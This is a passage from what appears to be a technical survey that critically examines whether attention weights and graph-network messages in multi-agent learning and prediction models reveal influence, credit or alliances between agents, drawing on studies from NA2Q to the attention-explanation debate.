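Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, use individual and pair terms to explain how a team's estimated value depends on its members. Each agent i first estimates the value Qᵢ of its own action from what it has observed. During training, the method combines these estimates:

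Q_total = f₀(s) + Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ αᵢⱼfᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

Here s is the state of the game, and fᵢ and fᵢⱼ are small networks whose outputs never fall when an agent's own estimate rises. The credits αᵢ and αᵢⱼ come from attention between the state and an encoding of the agents' observations. Softmax makes all the credits sum to 1, so with eight agents the total is divided among 8 individual and 28 pair terms.

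In a game where agents gather food and need help with food above their own level, agents 1 and 2 had individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03 at one step, while the pair had 0.10. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two had learned to cooperate. In a StarCraft battle, pair contributions were close to zero when agents were not working together, and one pair had a much larger contribution than the others while attacking an enemy from both sides.

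These numbers are closer to coalition values than ordinary attention weights are, but they can be divided between individuals and pairs in more than one way. If the correct total is Q_A + Q_B, the network can represent it with two individual terms and no pair term, or with the single pair term f_AB = Q_A + Q_B. Both versions give the same predictions, but only the second seems to show a partnership. The printed equation does not make the network put as much as possible into the individual terms.

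A credit is only part of a contribution, which is the credit times the function's output. A low contribution does not mean an agent is unimportant. In the StarCraft battle, agent 2 specialised in kiting (drawing enemies after it while avoiding their attacks), which the researchers call crucial to winning. Its contribution was high (1.089) once while kiting, but mostly negative over many games, perhaps because it tended to die early.

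Liu and colleagues checked whether the explanation was stable across training runs, which most work on learned graphs does not do. Over ten runs of this battle, the curves for the agents' individual functions had a standard deviation of 0.124, and they judge the curves consistent. The plots do not cover the pair functions, the ones that matter for coalitions.

Adding three-agent terms improved performance in StarCraft, but the researchers stopped at pairs because terms involving more agents are harder to display and interpret. An explanation limited to pairs may therefore leave out interactions like the −2 in game 1.

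Even a perfect pair term would differ from v({A,B}), the value A and B could obtain as a separate coalition, because the pair term describes how the two agents' action values combine while the rest of the team is present.

### Dividing agents among tasks

Kortvelesy and Prorok tested their method, QGNN, on coalition structure generation, the problem of dividing agents into the most valuable set of coalitions. QGNN uses message passing without attention. Two graph layers combine information from all the agents, and each agent receives a value for every action. A second network combines the values of the chosen actions into a value estimate for the team.

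In the test, 16 agents each choose one of four tasks. Every agent has a random value for every task, drawn from a gamma distribution with an average of 2. A coalition's value is the average of its members' values for its task, and an empty coalition carries a 10-point penalty. The team's reward combines the values of the four coalitions.

| Method | Best average reward |
|---|---|
| QGNN with QMIX's final network | 4.33 |
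| QGNN | 4.21 |
| QMIX with attention between agents | 4.06 |
| Three methods without communication | 3.53 |

The graph network found better divisions than the attention method, and both did better than agents that could not communicate. Kortvelesy and Prorok suggest that these agents each chose their own best task. A calculation supports this, since an agent's best value out of four averages 3.55. The calculation also implies that the reported rewards are averages over the four tasks, although the paper defines the reward as a sum.

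On that scale, a simple rule does at least as well as the learned methods. Sending the single best agent to each of three tasks and everyone else to the fourth gives an expected reward of about 4.4. The experiment compares QGNN only with other learning methods, not with the best possible division.

The task also provides little evidence about partnership. An agent's value for a task is the same whoever else chooses it, so no two agents work especially well or badly together. Agents affect each other only by raising or lowering the coalition's average.

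A second experiment is more informative about credit, because the correct individual rewards were known. Eight agents each had to guess a hidden number that depended on their own state and their neighbours' states, and the team received only the worst agent's reward. QGNN's learned individual values correlated with the true individual rewards at up to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for an attention method using the same graph and 0.27 for methods without communication. However, QGNN received the true dependency graph, so it learned how much each agent achieved but not who depended on whom.

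Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, use a graph network to move robots between existing firefighting teams. The designers supply a function F that gives the value of any set of robots in a team, and the network learns from examples of optimised assignments. Robot r may move from team i to team j only if

wⱼ[Fⱼ(Sⱼ ∪ {r}) − Fⱼ(Sⱼ)] > wᵢ[Fᵢ(Sᵢ) − Fᵢ(Sᵢ without r)]

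where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the teams' current members and the weights w represent the importance of each team's mission. The brackets contain the same kind of marginal contribution as the Shapley formula. In five trials with 15 physical robots, this method brought a simulated fire under control every time, while fixed teams succeeded twice. The teams and their values came from the designers, and the network learned only who should belong to which.

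### Teams that form without prior coordination

*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) centres on stability. In ad hoc teamwork, the designers control one agent, the learner, which must work with teammates it has never trained with. In the open version, teammates also join and leave during the game.

Their method, CIAO, is based on a coalitional affinity game. Each link has a number w(j,k), the value agent j gets from being in a coalition with agent k, and agent j's value for a coalition is the sum of w(j,k) over the other members k. Agents cannot transfer rewards to one another, so the relevant notion of stability is the strict core. A coalition structure is in the strict core if no set of agents could form a new coalition in which at least one of them gains and none loses.

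Wang and colleagues state that when affinities are symmetric, a team is in the strict core exactly when it maximises the agents' total value. They use this result to turn stability into an ordinary reward for the learner. As a general claim about affinity games, it is too strong. Suppose four agents have these symmetric affinities:

| Pair | Affinity |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| B and C | 4 |
| C and D | 3 |
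| Any other pair | −10 |

The structure {A,B}, {C,D} has the highest total reward, 12, with each of the four agents receiving 3. But B and C would each receive 4 if they left their partners for each other. This structure is therefore unstable, and a system that maximises total reward could produce alliances that some of their members would prefer to leave.

CIAO avoids this problem by requiring the part of each affinity that comes from working together to be non-negative. An agent then never loses by having another teammate, so the whole team can stay together. This stability is therefore partly assumed rather than learned. The constraint is reasonable for agents with a common goal, but it prevents the model from representing a teammate as a rival.

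The learner estimates the team's value as a sum of individual and pair terms, much as NA2Q does. The designers choose the graph. One version links the learner to every teammate but doesn't link the teammates to each other, and the other links every pair. Training used at most three agents at a time, and testing used up to five or nine.

The version with all links outperformed an earlier method, GPL, in most tests. The version centred on the learner seemed to work better in smaller teams and adapted better to unfamiliar types of teammate. Forcing the pair values to be negative made performance much worse, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their theory of stable teams.

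However, the experiments do not test whether teammates wanted to stay, because the environment selected them at random and kept each one for a certain number of steps. The "preferences" are terms the learner infers from the task's reward, not choices the teammates made. Better performance shows that the constraints help the learner cooperate, but not that the resulting teams were stable.

### Alliances that the reward does not fix

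Most of these experiments give the agents no freedom to choose their allies:

| Method | Where the groups come from | What determines common interests |
|---|---|---|
| HAMA | Designers supply them | Fixed roles, such as predator and prey |
| BGC | Nearness | One shared reward |
| GACG and its successor | Clustering of recent observations | One shared reward |
| NA2Q | No separate groups, a term for every pair | One shared reward |
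| QGNN | Agents learn which task to choose | One shared reward |
| CIAO | The whole current team | A common task |
| Robot reallocation | Designers supply the teams, the network learns membership | One overall mission |

An exception is Koresis (2023), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Overlapping Coalition Formation*, a thesis in which agents propose coalitions and others accept or refuse. Each agent has a type, and each coalition attempts a task and divides the reward or penalty equally. An agent can join several coalitions as long as it has resources left. The agents are uncertain how well two types work together, so they rely on estimates called degrees of cooperation.

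One version updates these estimates with a graph attention network. Its nodes are the agent types, each linked to every other, and the attention weight between two types becomes their new degree of cooperation. With 250 agents of ten types, the system earned a total of 57,300 without updates, 428,505 with a simple averaging rule and 755,880 with attention.

These totals do not show that the attention weights were accurate. In the printed formula, each pair of types in a coalition contributes a base reward times the pair's degree of cooperation, and the coalition's reward is the sum of these contributions. Penalties scale the same way. The formula does not distinguish the true degree from the current estimate, so changing the estimates would change the score even if the agents formed the same coalitions.

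The network's input is also poorly suited to finding partners. Each node's features are the number of agents of that type and their total reward. If types B and C have equal numbers and equal totals, their features are identical, and a standard attention layer gives them the same weight, even if type A always succeeds with B and fails with C. Koresis evaluates the methods by reward and running time, which would not reveal this error.

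Diplomacy would be a more demanding test. Its seven players compete for territory and can make and break alliances as they choose. No published study seems to have trained a graph attention network on Diplomacy, or on a similar mixed-motive game, and compared its weights with the alliances that form. Such a comparison would need either an independent record of who was allied with whom, which a game designed with hidden coalitions could provide, or a separate measure of influence, such as one based on Shapley values.

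## Reading influence from models that predict or simulate behaviour

The attention layers described so far are part of systems that learn to act. Researchers can instead fit a graph model to recorded behaviour, or simulate a population and compare it with a real one, and then read influence from the model's links. Neither approach requires access to the agents' policies, so both also work for footballers and social media users. However, the links are part of an observer's model, so anything that helps predict agent A's behaviour can strengthen a link to A, even if A never responds to it.

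### Attention fitted to recorded movement

Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, built a model that predicts what each agent in a group will do next. It computes two vectors from each agent's features, a message eⱼ and a short attention vector aⱼ. The weight that receiver i gives to sender j depends on the distance between their attention vectors:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖aᵢ − aₖ‖²)

The model adds up the other agents' messages in these proportions, joins the result to i's own features and makes a prediction.

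The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so the score is the same in both directions. As in the GATv2 layer with one shared matrix, softmax can still produce one-sided weights. Suppose the attention vectors are single numbers, 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The score between B and C is −4 in both directions, but C gives B a weight of 0.99 while B gives C only 0.05. The weights differ because A is closer to B than C is, but an analyst might misread them as showing that C follows B.

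Hoshen tested VAIN on 50 bouncing balls, on the positions of professional footballers up to four seconds ahead, and on which chess piece would move next. The comparisons include CommNet, with its equal weights, and Interaction Networks, which compute a separate message for every pair:

| Task | No interaction | CommNet | Interaction Networks | VAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls (error, lower is better) | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.139 | 0.135 |
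| Football (error in metres) | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Chess (accuracy, higher is better) | 13.3% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 30.1% |

The attention maps were clearest for the balls. In one example, VAIN gave more weight to a ball on a collision course than to a nearer ball that was going to miss. In football, it gave the most attention to the nearest players, roughly equal amounts to the other outfield players, and usually none to the goalkeeper. Hoshen found the chess maps hard to interpret and suggested this was because chess involves complex interactions among many pieces at once.

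Attention made a large difference to prediction only for the balls. In football, it reduced the average error by about a centimetre compared with CommNet's equal weights, so the differences shown in a map of the football weights barely affected the predictions.

The football data also covered only the home team. If two defenders both react to the same attacker, one defender's movement helps predict the other's, even if neither pays attention to the other. A model without data on the attacker could attribute this to a link between the defenders.

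### Inferring the type of each link

*Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that infers a type of link for each pair of objects, where one type can mean "no link". An encoder uses the objects' observed movements to give each pair a probability for every link type. A decoder then predicts how the objects will move next, using a different message network for each type. The encoder and decoder train together, without labels for the correct links.

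A decoder that ignores the links and keeps everything at its current velocity can predict a single time step almost as well as one that uses them. Kipf and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict ten steps ahead, where ignoring the links causes larger errors.

They tested it on simulated systems with known links. Springs joined about half the pairs of particles in the first system. In the second, every pair of charged particles either attracted or repelled each other. The third consisted of oscillators, about half of whose pairs were coupled. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the percentage of links that each method identified correctly:

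| Method | Springs | Charged particles | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 objects, correlation between paths | 52.4% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 objects, Neural Relational Inference | 99.9% | 82.1% | 96.0% |
| 5 objects, encoder trained on the true links | 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 objects, Neural Relational Inference | 98.4% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 10 objects, encoder trained on the true links | 98.8% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

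This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking graph, because the researchers could check every link. It also shows a limit of learning links through prediction. With ten charged particles, the recorded motion contained enough information for an encoder to identify 94.6% of the links, but a model trained to predict motion identified only 70.8%.

A model can predict well even when some of its inferred links are wrong. Kipf and colleagues describe their model's predictions for five charged particles as on par with those of a model given the true links, although nearly a fifth of the inferred links were wrong. The two models' prediction errors differed by about 1% one step ahead, but by 24% twenty steps ahead. Their explanation is that distant particles hardly affect each other, so mistaking attraction for repulsion between them does little harm. If the same holds for agents, accurate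 predictions give little assurance that the weaker links are right, including whether they connect friends or enemies.

In recordings of a person walking, the model found a link type that mostly joined one hand to the other limbs, especially the opposite hand. It predicted long stretches of movement better than a model that linked every pair of joints. A model that used the actual skeleton as its graph predicted poorly. Both hands follow the rhythm of the walk, so each hand's position is a good predictor of the other's, even though neither hand pushes the other.

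The basketball test has no correct answer to compare the results with. Kipf and colleagues used four-second recordings of a common attacking move, with five nodes for the ball, two attackers and the two defenders marking them. One link type mostly connected the ball and the ball handler to everyone else, and the other mostly connected the remaining three players. The researchers consider this structure important because the ball and its handler are central to the move. But distinguishing the links did not improve the model's predictions, which were only as good as those of a model that linked every pair in the same way.

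### Relational Forward Models

In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of analysis to trained agents. They trained agents on three small grid games, recorded 500,000 episodes of the trained agents playing, and then trained a separate graph network on these episodes to predict each agent's next action. They kept another 2,500 episodes for testing.

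The graph has a node for every agent and every object, such as an apple. Links run from each object to each agent, and between the agents. The input says only which nodes a link joins, so the network has to work out what each link means. A graph network processes the graph in three stages:

1. For each link, one network computes a message vector from the features of the sender and receiver.
2. For each node, the model adds up the incoming messages, and a second network uses the total to update the node's features.
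3. A third network updates a summary of the whole graph, which the first two networks can use in the next round.

A Relational Forward Model runs three such blocks in a row. The middle one has a memory, so predictions can depend on what happened earlier in the episode. The last block outputs the probabilities of each agent's possible actions.

A sender's message here can differ in every component from one receiver to another, whereas in VAIN a sender has one message for all receivers and the link only scales it.

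Tacchetti and colleagues measured how many steps each model could predict before its first mistake. All the models did about equally well in Cooperative Navigation, where two agents must cover two tiles. In the other two games, the Relational Forward Model did better than VAIN and Neural Relational Inference. The researchers suggest that inferring the links at the start does not suit games in which the relations that matter become clear only gradually.

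In one game, even a memoryless version of Tacchetti and colleagues' model predicted behaviour better than VAIN. They conclude that richer messages work better than simple attention weights for this task. If so, one weight per link leaves out some of the information needed to predict behaviour. But the memoryless version apparently had two rounds of message passing, while VAIN had one, so the extra round may explain part of the difference.

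A version of the model with no links between different nodes made some of the worst predictions, which the researchers take to mean that relations carry most of the predictive information. This result doesn't show how much the agents influence each other, because removing those links also removed the agents' direct connections to the apples and other objects they were pursuing.

### Message length as influence

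Tacchetti and colleagues studied influence in Stag Hunt, the game in which the memoryless version also beat VAIN. Two agents move for 32 steps around a grid with twelve apples and three stags. An agent can collect an apple alone for a reward of 5, but both agents must stand on a stag to catch it, for a reward of 10.

The researchers measured a sender's influence on a receiver by the length of the message vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a similar measure for attention layers, but theirs multiplies a vector by a separate attention weight. A Relational Forward Model has no such weights dividing up a fixed total, so one message can grow longer without another getting shorter.

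Three results support this interpretation:

- **Next moves.** Message lengths from apples and stags predicted which of them an agent would move towards or away from at the next step. The longest message was the most informative, and predictive power fell sharply further down the ranking.
- **Stags.** The message from a stag to an agent became much longer when the stag became available and shorter after the agents caught it. The message between the two agents was also longer just before they caught a stag than just after (p < 0.05). Apples, which an agent can collect alone, had no such effect (p = 0.27).
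- **Scarcity.** The fewer apples were available, the longer the message between the agents (a correlation of −0.39). Tacchetti and colleagues attribute this to competition for the remaining apples.

The first result tests the measure because it compares message length with something the agents then did. However, it concerns objects, and the researchers did not run the same test for messages between agents. The evidence about teammates is that message length changed when the game's rules gave them a reason to take account of each other.

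Message length correlates only modestly with scarcity, which accounts for about 15% of its variation. Apples also tend to get scarcer during an episode, so time may explain some of the correlation. The messages grew longer both when the agents needed each other to catch a stag and when they were competing for apples, so length alone cannot distinguish a partner from a rival.

Message lengths should also be interpreted cautiously because the receiving node uses only the sum of its messages, and many different sets of messages have the same effect. Suppose A receives one-number messages of 1 from B and 3 from C, which sum to 4. Another network could subtract 3 from each message, giving −2 and 0, and add 6 back to the sum. Its predictions would be identical, but the lengths would now be 2 for B's message and 0 for C's, reversing their ranking. The same adjustment is possible in Stag Hunt, because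 collected items stay in the graph and every agent always receives the same number of messages.

This freedom matters in practice. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate, and then compared the messages with the true forces. They took the message components that varied most and measured how well the forces could account for them, where 1 is a perfect fit:

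| Type of message | Fit with the true forces |
|---|---|
| 100 components, no constraint | 0.000 to 0.036 |
| As many components as the space has dimensions (2 or 3) | 0.947 to 1.000 |
| 100 components, penalty on size, springs and orbits | 0.977 to 1.000 |
| 100 components, penalty on size, charged particles | 0.002 to 0.004 |

Ordinary messages had almost no direct relation to the forces, even though the network had learned from the motion those forces produced. Limiting the number of components in each message fixed this in every system. Penalising large messages fixed it in most systems, but not for charged particles.

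Tacchetti and colleagues describe neither kind of constraint in their model. Cranmer and colleagues did not test message length, so their result doesn't refute the Stag Hunt findings. But it means that a researcher cannot assume message length measures influence in a new system just because the model predicts well.

The readings also depend on which agents the researchers recorded. For the master's thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models*, Höpner (2020) rebuilt two of the three games and trained new agents. In Stag Hunt, these agents raced for the nearest apples and did not work together to catch stags, so a long message between them could hardly have signalled an approaching joint capture.

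Höpner's version of the model also predicted actions much less accurately than the original, possibly because the agents behaved differently. The thesis does not test message length, but it shows that high accuracy can be easy to reach. In Cooperative Navigation, the trained agents went to a tile and stayed there, so always predicting "stay" was right 88% of the time.

### Giving influence a sign

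To find out whether influence was helpful or harmful, Tacchetti and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward each agent would receive by the end of the episode. Half the training graphs had links between the teammates and half did not, so the model learned to make predictions in both cases. B's influence on A is then the difference between two estimates:

influence of B on A = (A's predicted return with the link) − (A's predicted return without it)

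The researchers take a positive difference to mean that B is helping A, and a negative one to mean that B is hindering A. In Stag Hunt, the difference was positive around the time of a capture and largest when the agents caught the stag. This is correct, since neither agent could have caught the stag alone.

Without the link, the model still predicts A's return in a game that includes B, but it has to average over where B might be. Suppose A can expect a return of 30 when B is near a stag and 20 when B is far away, and the two are equally likely given the model's other inputs. The estimate without the link is then 25, so B's influence is +5 when B is near the stag and −5 when it is far away. A negative value means only that B is less helpful than usual, and it can occur even if B never harms A.

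If both estimates are accurate, these differences average to zero over all the positions B might be in. A teammate that always helps by the same amount would score zero throughout. The method can therefore identify moments when B's situation is unusually good or bad for A, but averaging the scores over many games would not show whether B is an ally or an enemy.

Removing the link also changes only the information the model receives about B, not B's behaviour in the recorded game. The result is a difference between two predictions. Showing that B caused the change in A's return would require changing B's action in the game itself.

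### A simulated network of a thousand agents

In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents on the links of a real social network without giving them the strength of each link. They then checked whether the agents' attention weights resembled the real strengths.

The agents play a consensus and truth-finding game with up to 1,000 players. The truth is either 0 or 1, and in each of 20 rounds an agent can guess 0, guess 1 or wait. Some agents receive a private clue, a noisy number centred on the truth. In the network from the social media site Bluesky, only about 14% of agents do. Every agent also sees its neighbours' previous guesses.

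The reward combines accuracy and agreement:

reward = (1 − c) × accuracy + c × conformity

The accuracy reward is 0.1 for a correct guess, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for waiting. The conformity reward is averaged over the agent's neighbours. A guess earns 0.1 for each neighbour that made the same guess and loses 0.2 for each one that guessed differently or waited, while waiting earns 0. At c = 0 the reward depends only on accuracy, and at c = 0.8 it is 80% conformity.

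Agents could learn to agree by saying 0 every time, whatever the truth is. To prevent this, the researchers randomly swap the meanings of 0 and 1 for each agent at the start of every episode. Agents can then agree only by responding to one another.

All the agents share one policy network. An attention layer weights the guesses of an agent's neighbours and its own last guess, and the network combines the result with the agent's private clue and a memory of earlier rounds. The attention layer also takes in a learned identity vector for each agent, so unlike an ordinary graph attention layer, it can learn to treat two neighbours differently even if they made the same guess.

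The weights change as the guesses change, so Seier and colleagues averaged them over 200 episodes, or 4,000 rounds. They also computed the weights with every agent making the same guess. For a typical agent, this moved only about 1% of the attention from one neighbour to another, and about 4% in the worst case. The averages are therefore reliable estimates of the weights. The small shift also suggests that the weights depend mostly on a neighbour's identity and very little on its latest guess.

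In tests on artificial networks, the attention patterns were plausible. In a network of five clusters, truth-seeking agents gave extra weight to neighbours that connected different clusters, which can pass on information from other clusters. In a network with a few highly connected agents, fully conforming agents followed the most central one, and agreement spread outwards from it. This suggests that the weights reflect what the agents need from one another. However, both the network and the reward differed between the two tests, so it is unclear which caused the difference in attention.

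An agent's guesses can also differ from its best estimate of the truth. The researchers trained a separate output to estimate the truth from each agent's memory, and conforming agents often guessed the opposite of what this output indicated. In such a population, a large attention weight may mean that a neighbour affects an agent's guesses without changing its estimate of the truth.

### The perceived-importance score

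To compare simulated and real weights, Seier and colleagues gave each agent a score for how much attention it receives:

PI(i) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ dⱼwⱼᵢ

The sum runs over the nᵢ agents j that attend to i, wⱼᵢ is the weight j gives to i, and dⱼ is the number of agents that j attends to. In the simulation, each agent counts as one of its own neighbours. Multiplying by dⱼ is the same as dividing each weight by an equal share, 1/dⱼ, so a weight of 0.4 from an agent that attends to five agents counts as 2.

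A network shaped like a star illustrates why this is necessary. Suppose 99 outer agents are each linked to one central agent, and everyone divides their attention equally. The central agent gives each agent, including itself, 0.01, while each outer agent gives 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to the centre. Adding up the attention received gives 49.51 for the centre and 0.51 for an outer agent, although nobody has shown any preference. The perceived importance of an outer agent is

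(2 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.01) / 2 = 1

and the centre's is also 1. The score measures how strongly an agent's neighbours favour it, so an agent with one devoted follower can score higher than one with a large audience.

### Comparison with Bluesky and Congress

The main real network came from Bluesky's machine-learning community. Starting from three users, Seier and colleagues collected 1,000 accounts with 14,559 one-way links. They measured each link's strength as the number of likes the first account gave the second, divided by the number of the second account's posts in the data. They then scaled each account's outgoing strengths to sum to 1, as attention weights do. Because the real data have no links from accounts to themselves, the researchers also removed such links from the simulation and rescaled the rest.

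Seier and colleagues grouped the accounts by number of incoming links and compared the simulated and real distributions of scores within each group. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They varied conformity in steps of 5 percentage points, and the match was best at 80%. They conclude that strongly conforming agents come closest to the people in their data.

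The best simulation was competitive with the strongest of five simple formulas that involve no learning. One of these, the Jaccard index, weights a link by how much the two accounts' neighbours overlap. Even giving everyone equal weight did well on mean squared error, a more basic measure, because the average score was close to 1. Equal weights did worse on the Wasserstein measure because they don't reproduce how widely the real scores vary.

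Matching a simple formula is a respectable result for agents that learned without any data on likes, but it doesn't show that learning in the game makes the weights realistic. The researchers also used the same data to choose the best of 21 conformity levels, whereas the formulas had no settings to adjust.

The comparison is between distributions of scores, so it cannot show that the simulation identified the right people. If two accounts each have five incoming links and real scores of 2 and 0.5, a simulation that gave the first 0.5 and the second 2 would match the distribution perfectly while getting both accounts wrong. Testing whether attention weights show who influences whom would require a link-by-link comparison.

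The simulation also did not reproduce a group of real accounts that had few incoming links but high scores. These scores come from very active users who concentrate their likes on a few favourites. If only one user likes an account's posts, and that user likes posts by 100 accounts but gives this one 10% of their likes, the account scores 100 × 0.1 = 10. Someone looking for close ties would most want to find these strong individual preferences.

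The second network covered 475 members of the US Congress on X, formerly Twitter. It had 13,289 links, based on how often members reposted, quoted, replied to or mentioned one another over four months in 2022. The simulation did not reproduce the distribution of scores at any of the conformity levels plotted, and none of the five formulas fitted well. Seier and colleagues suggest that politicians have motives missing from the game, such as gaining influence and protecting their reputations.

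This failure matters for studying coalitions because Congress divides largely into two known parties. The data may be part of the problem. A like usually signals approval, but members of Congress also reply to and mention their opponents to criticise them, so a strong link may join two rivals.

Even a close match on every link would show only that the simulated weights resemble patterns of likes. People often like posts they already agree with, so a like does not show that the post changed anyone's opinion. Researchers could test the weights more directly by cutting one agent's link to a neighbour in the simulation, replaying the same episode and checking whether the agent's guesses change. Seier and colleagues removed the agents' memory and identity labels in separate experiments, and accuracy fell on both social media networks, but they did not remove individual links.

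## Whether attention weights show what the trained network uses

Removing the neighbour with the largest attention weight can leave what an agent receives unchanged. Suppose agent A gives B a weight of 0.9 and D a weight of 0.1, and both send A the number 4. A receives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4, as it would with any other split of the weights between B and D. If B drops out and the layer renormalises the remaining weights, D's weight rises to 1 and A still receives 4.

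Query-key attention can give unequal weights to equal messages, because one matrix produces a sender's score and another produces its message. Senders B and D may differ only in features that affect the score. In the original graph attention layer, the score and the message both come from the vector Whⱼ, so exact duplicates get equal weights, but nearly equal messages can get very different weights. Teammates that see the same part of the environment will often have similar information to send.

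A weight can also mislead when an agent's own features have a path around the attention layer, as in Iqbal and Sha's critic. Suppose agent A's policy scores an action by adding 10 times a number from A's observation to 0.01 times the attention output, where both the number and the attention output lie between 0 and 1. A's observation can then change the score by up to 10, while all the other agents together can change it by at most 0.01. A heat map of the weights on the other agents would look the same if A depended on them completely.

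Both examples concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the trained network uses to reach its output. Researchers measure it by changing an input, a link or a weight and observing the effect on the output. Many of the tests come from a dispute about language models.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

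Most of their models used an LSTM to read a text in both directions, gave each word an attention weight, and made a prediction from the weighted sum. They compared the weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient measures how sharply the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in output when the word is deleted. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Where there are two figures, each is for one of the two classes of text.

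| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model processes each word separately before applying attention, and its weights agreed much better with the gradient. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it, so the weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word alone. The same distinction should matter for agents. A network that encodes each agent's observation separately and then applies one attention layer resembles the averaging model, while a network whose agents exchange messages before that layer is closer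 to the LSTM.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on the word "waste". They found very different weights that emphasized "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that highlighting the words with the most attention can be misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the prediction.

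Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other importance measures convincing but objected to how they substituted attention weights. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

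Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions with equal weights. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped the news tasks from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". By that standard, Cooperative Navigation was also a poor test of Iqbal and Sha's weights.

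Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. To test whether the alternatives were equally informative, they imposed each set of weights on a simpler model that processed every word separately:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
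|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks and practically tied on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary. However, this test measures whether the weights pick out informative words, not whether the original model relies on those words. A high weight could likewise identify a well-informed teammate whose message the policy hardly uses.

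Later work supports part of the reply. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with different attention weights on two further tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but this did not produce different weights on either task. Alternative weights may therefore be unusually easy to find in binary classification, where a model reduces a whole text to one number.

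Neither side showed that attention weights are faithful in general. According to *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026), the consensus for graph networks is that attention weights are unreliable for attributing an output to its inputs.

### Following weights through several layers

When a network has several attention layers, researchers often average each link's weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this throws away the order in which information travels. Their method, GATT, scores a link by its effect on one target node:

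1. It finds every place where the link appears on a path to the target.
2. At each place, it multiplies the link's weight by all the later weights on that path.
3. It adds up the results.

Their worked example has two layers, with node 27 as the target and node 40 as the sender. In the last layer, node 27 gives node 40 a weight of 0.25. In the first layer, it gives node 40 a weight of 0.9, but the information it gathers there reaches the output only through its link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer. The score is therefore

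0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

The average of the two weights would be 0.575, because averaging ignores how much the last layer reduces the 0.9.

GATT can also rank links differently from averaging. In the earlier example with two layers of identical weights, A gave 0.2 to itself, 0.7 to B and 0.1 to C, while B gave 0.8 to C. Averaging ranks B's link from C first, at 0.8, even though it affects A only through B. GATT gives that link 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A's link from B scores 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.84, and its link from C scores 0.12. The 0.84 doesn't mean that B's own observation matters most, because it is a score for the link, and much of what travels along the link comes from C.

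Shin and colleagues tested GATT on neural networks that classify nodes, such as papers in the Cora citation graph. They weakened one link at a time and measured how much the neural network's confidence in its original answer fell and whether the answer changed. In a synthetic task called Infection, the neural network had to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, so the links that mattered were those on the path between the two.

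| Test | GAT: GATT | GAT: averaged weights | GATv2: GATT | GATv2: averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the drop in confidence (Cora, two layers) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Finding links that change the answer (Cora, two layers) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Finding links on the true path (Infection, three layers) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

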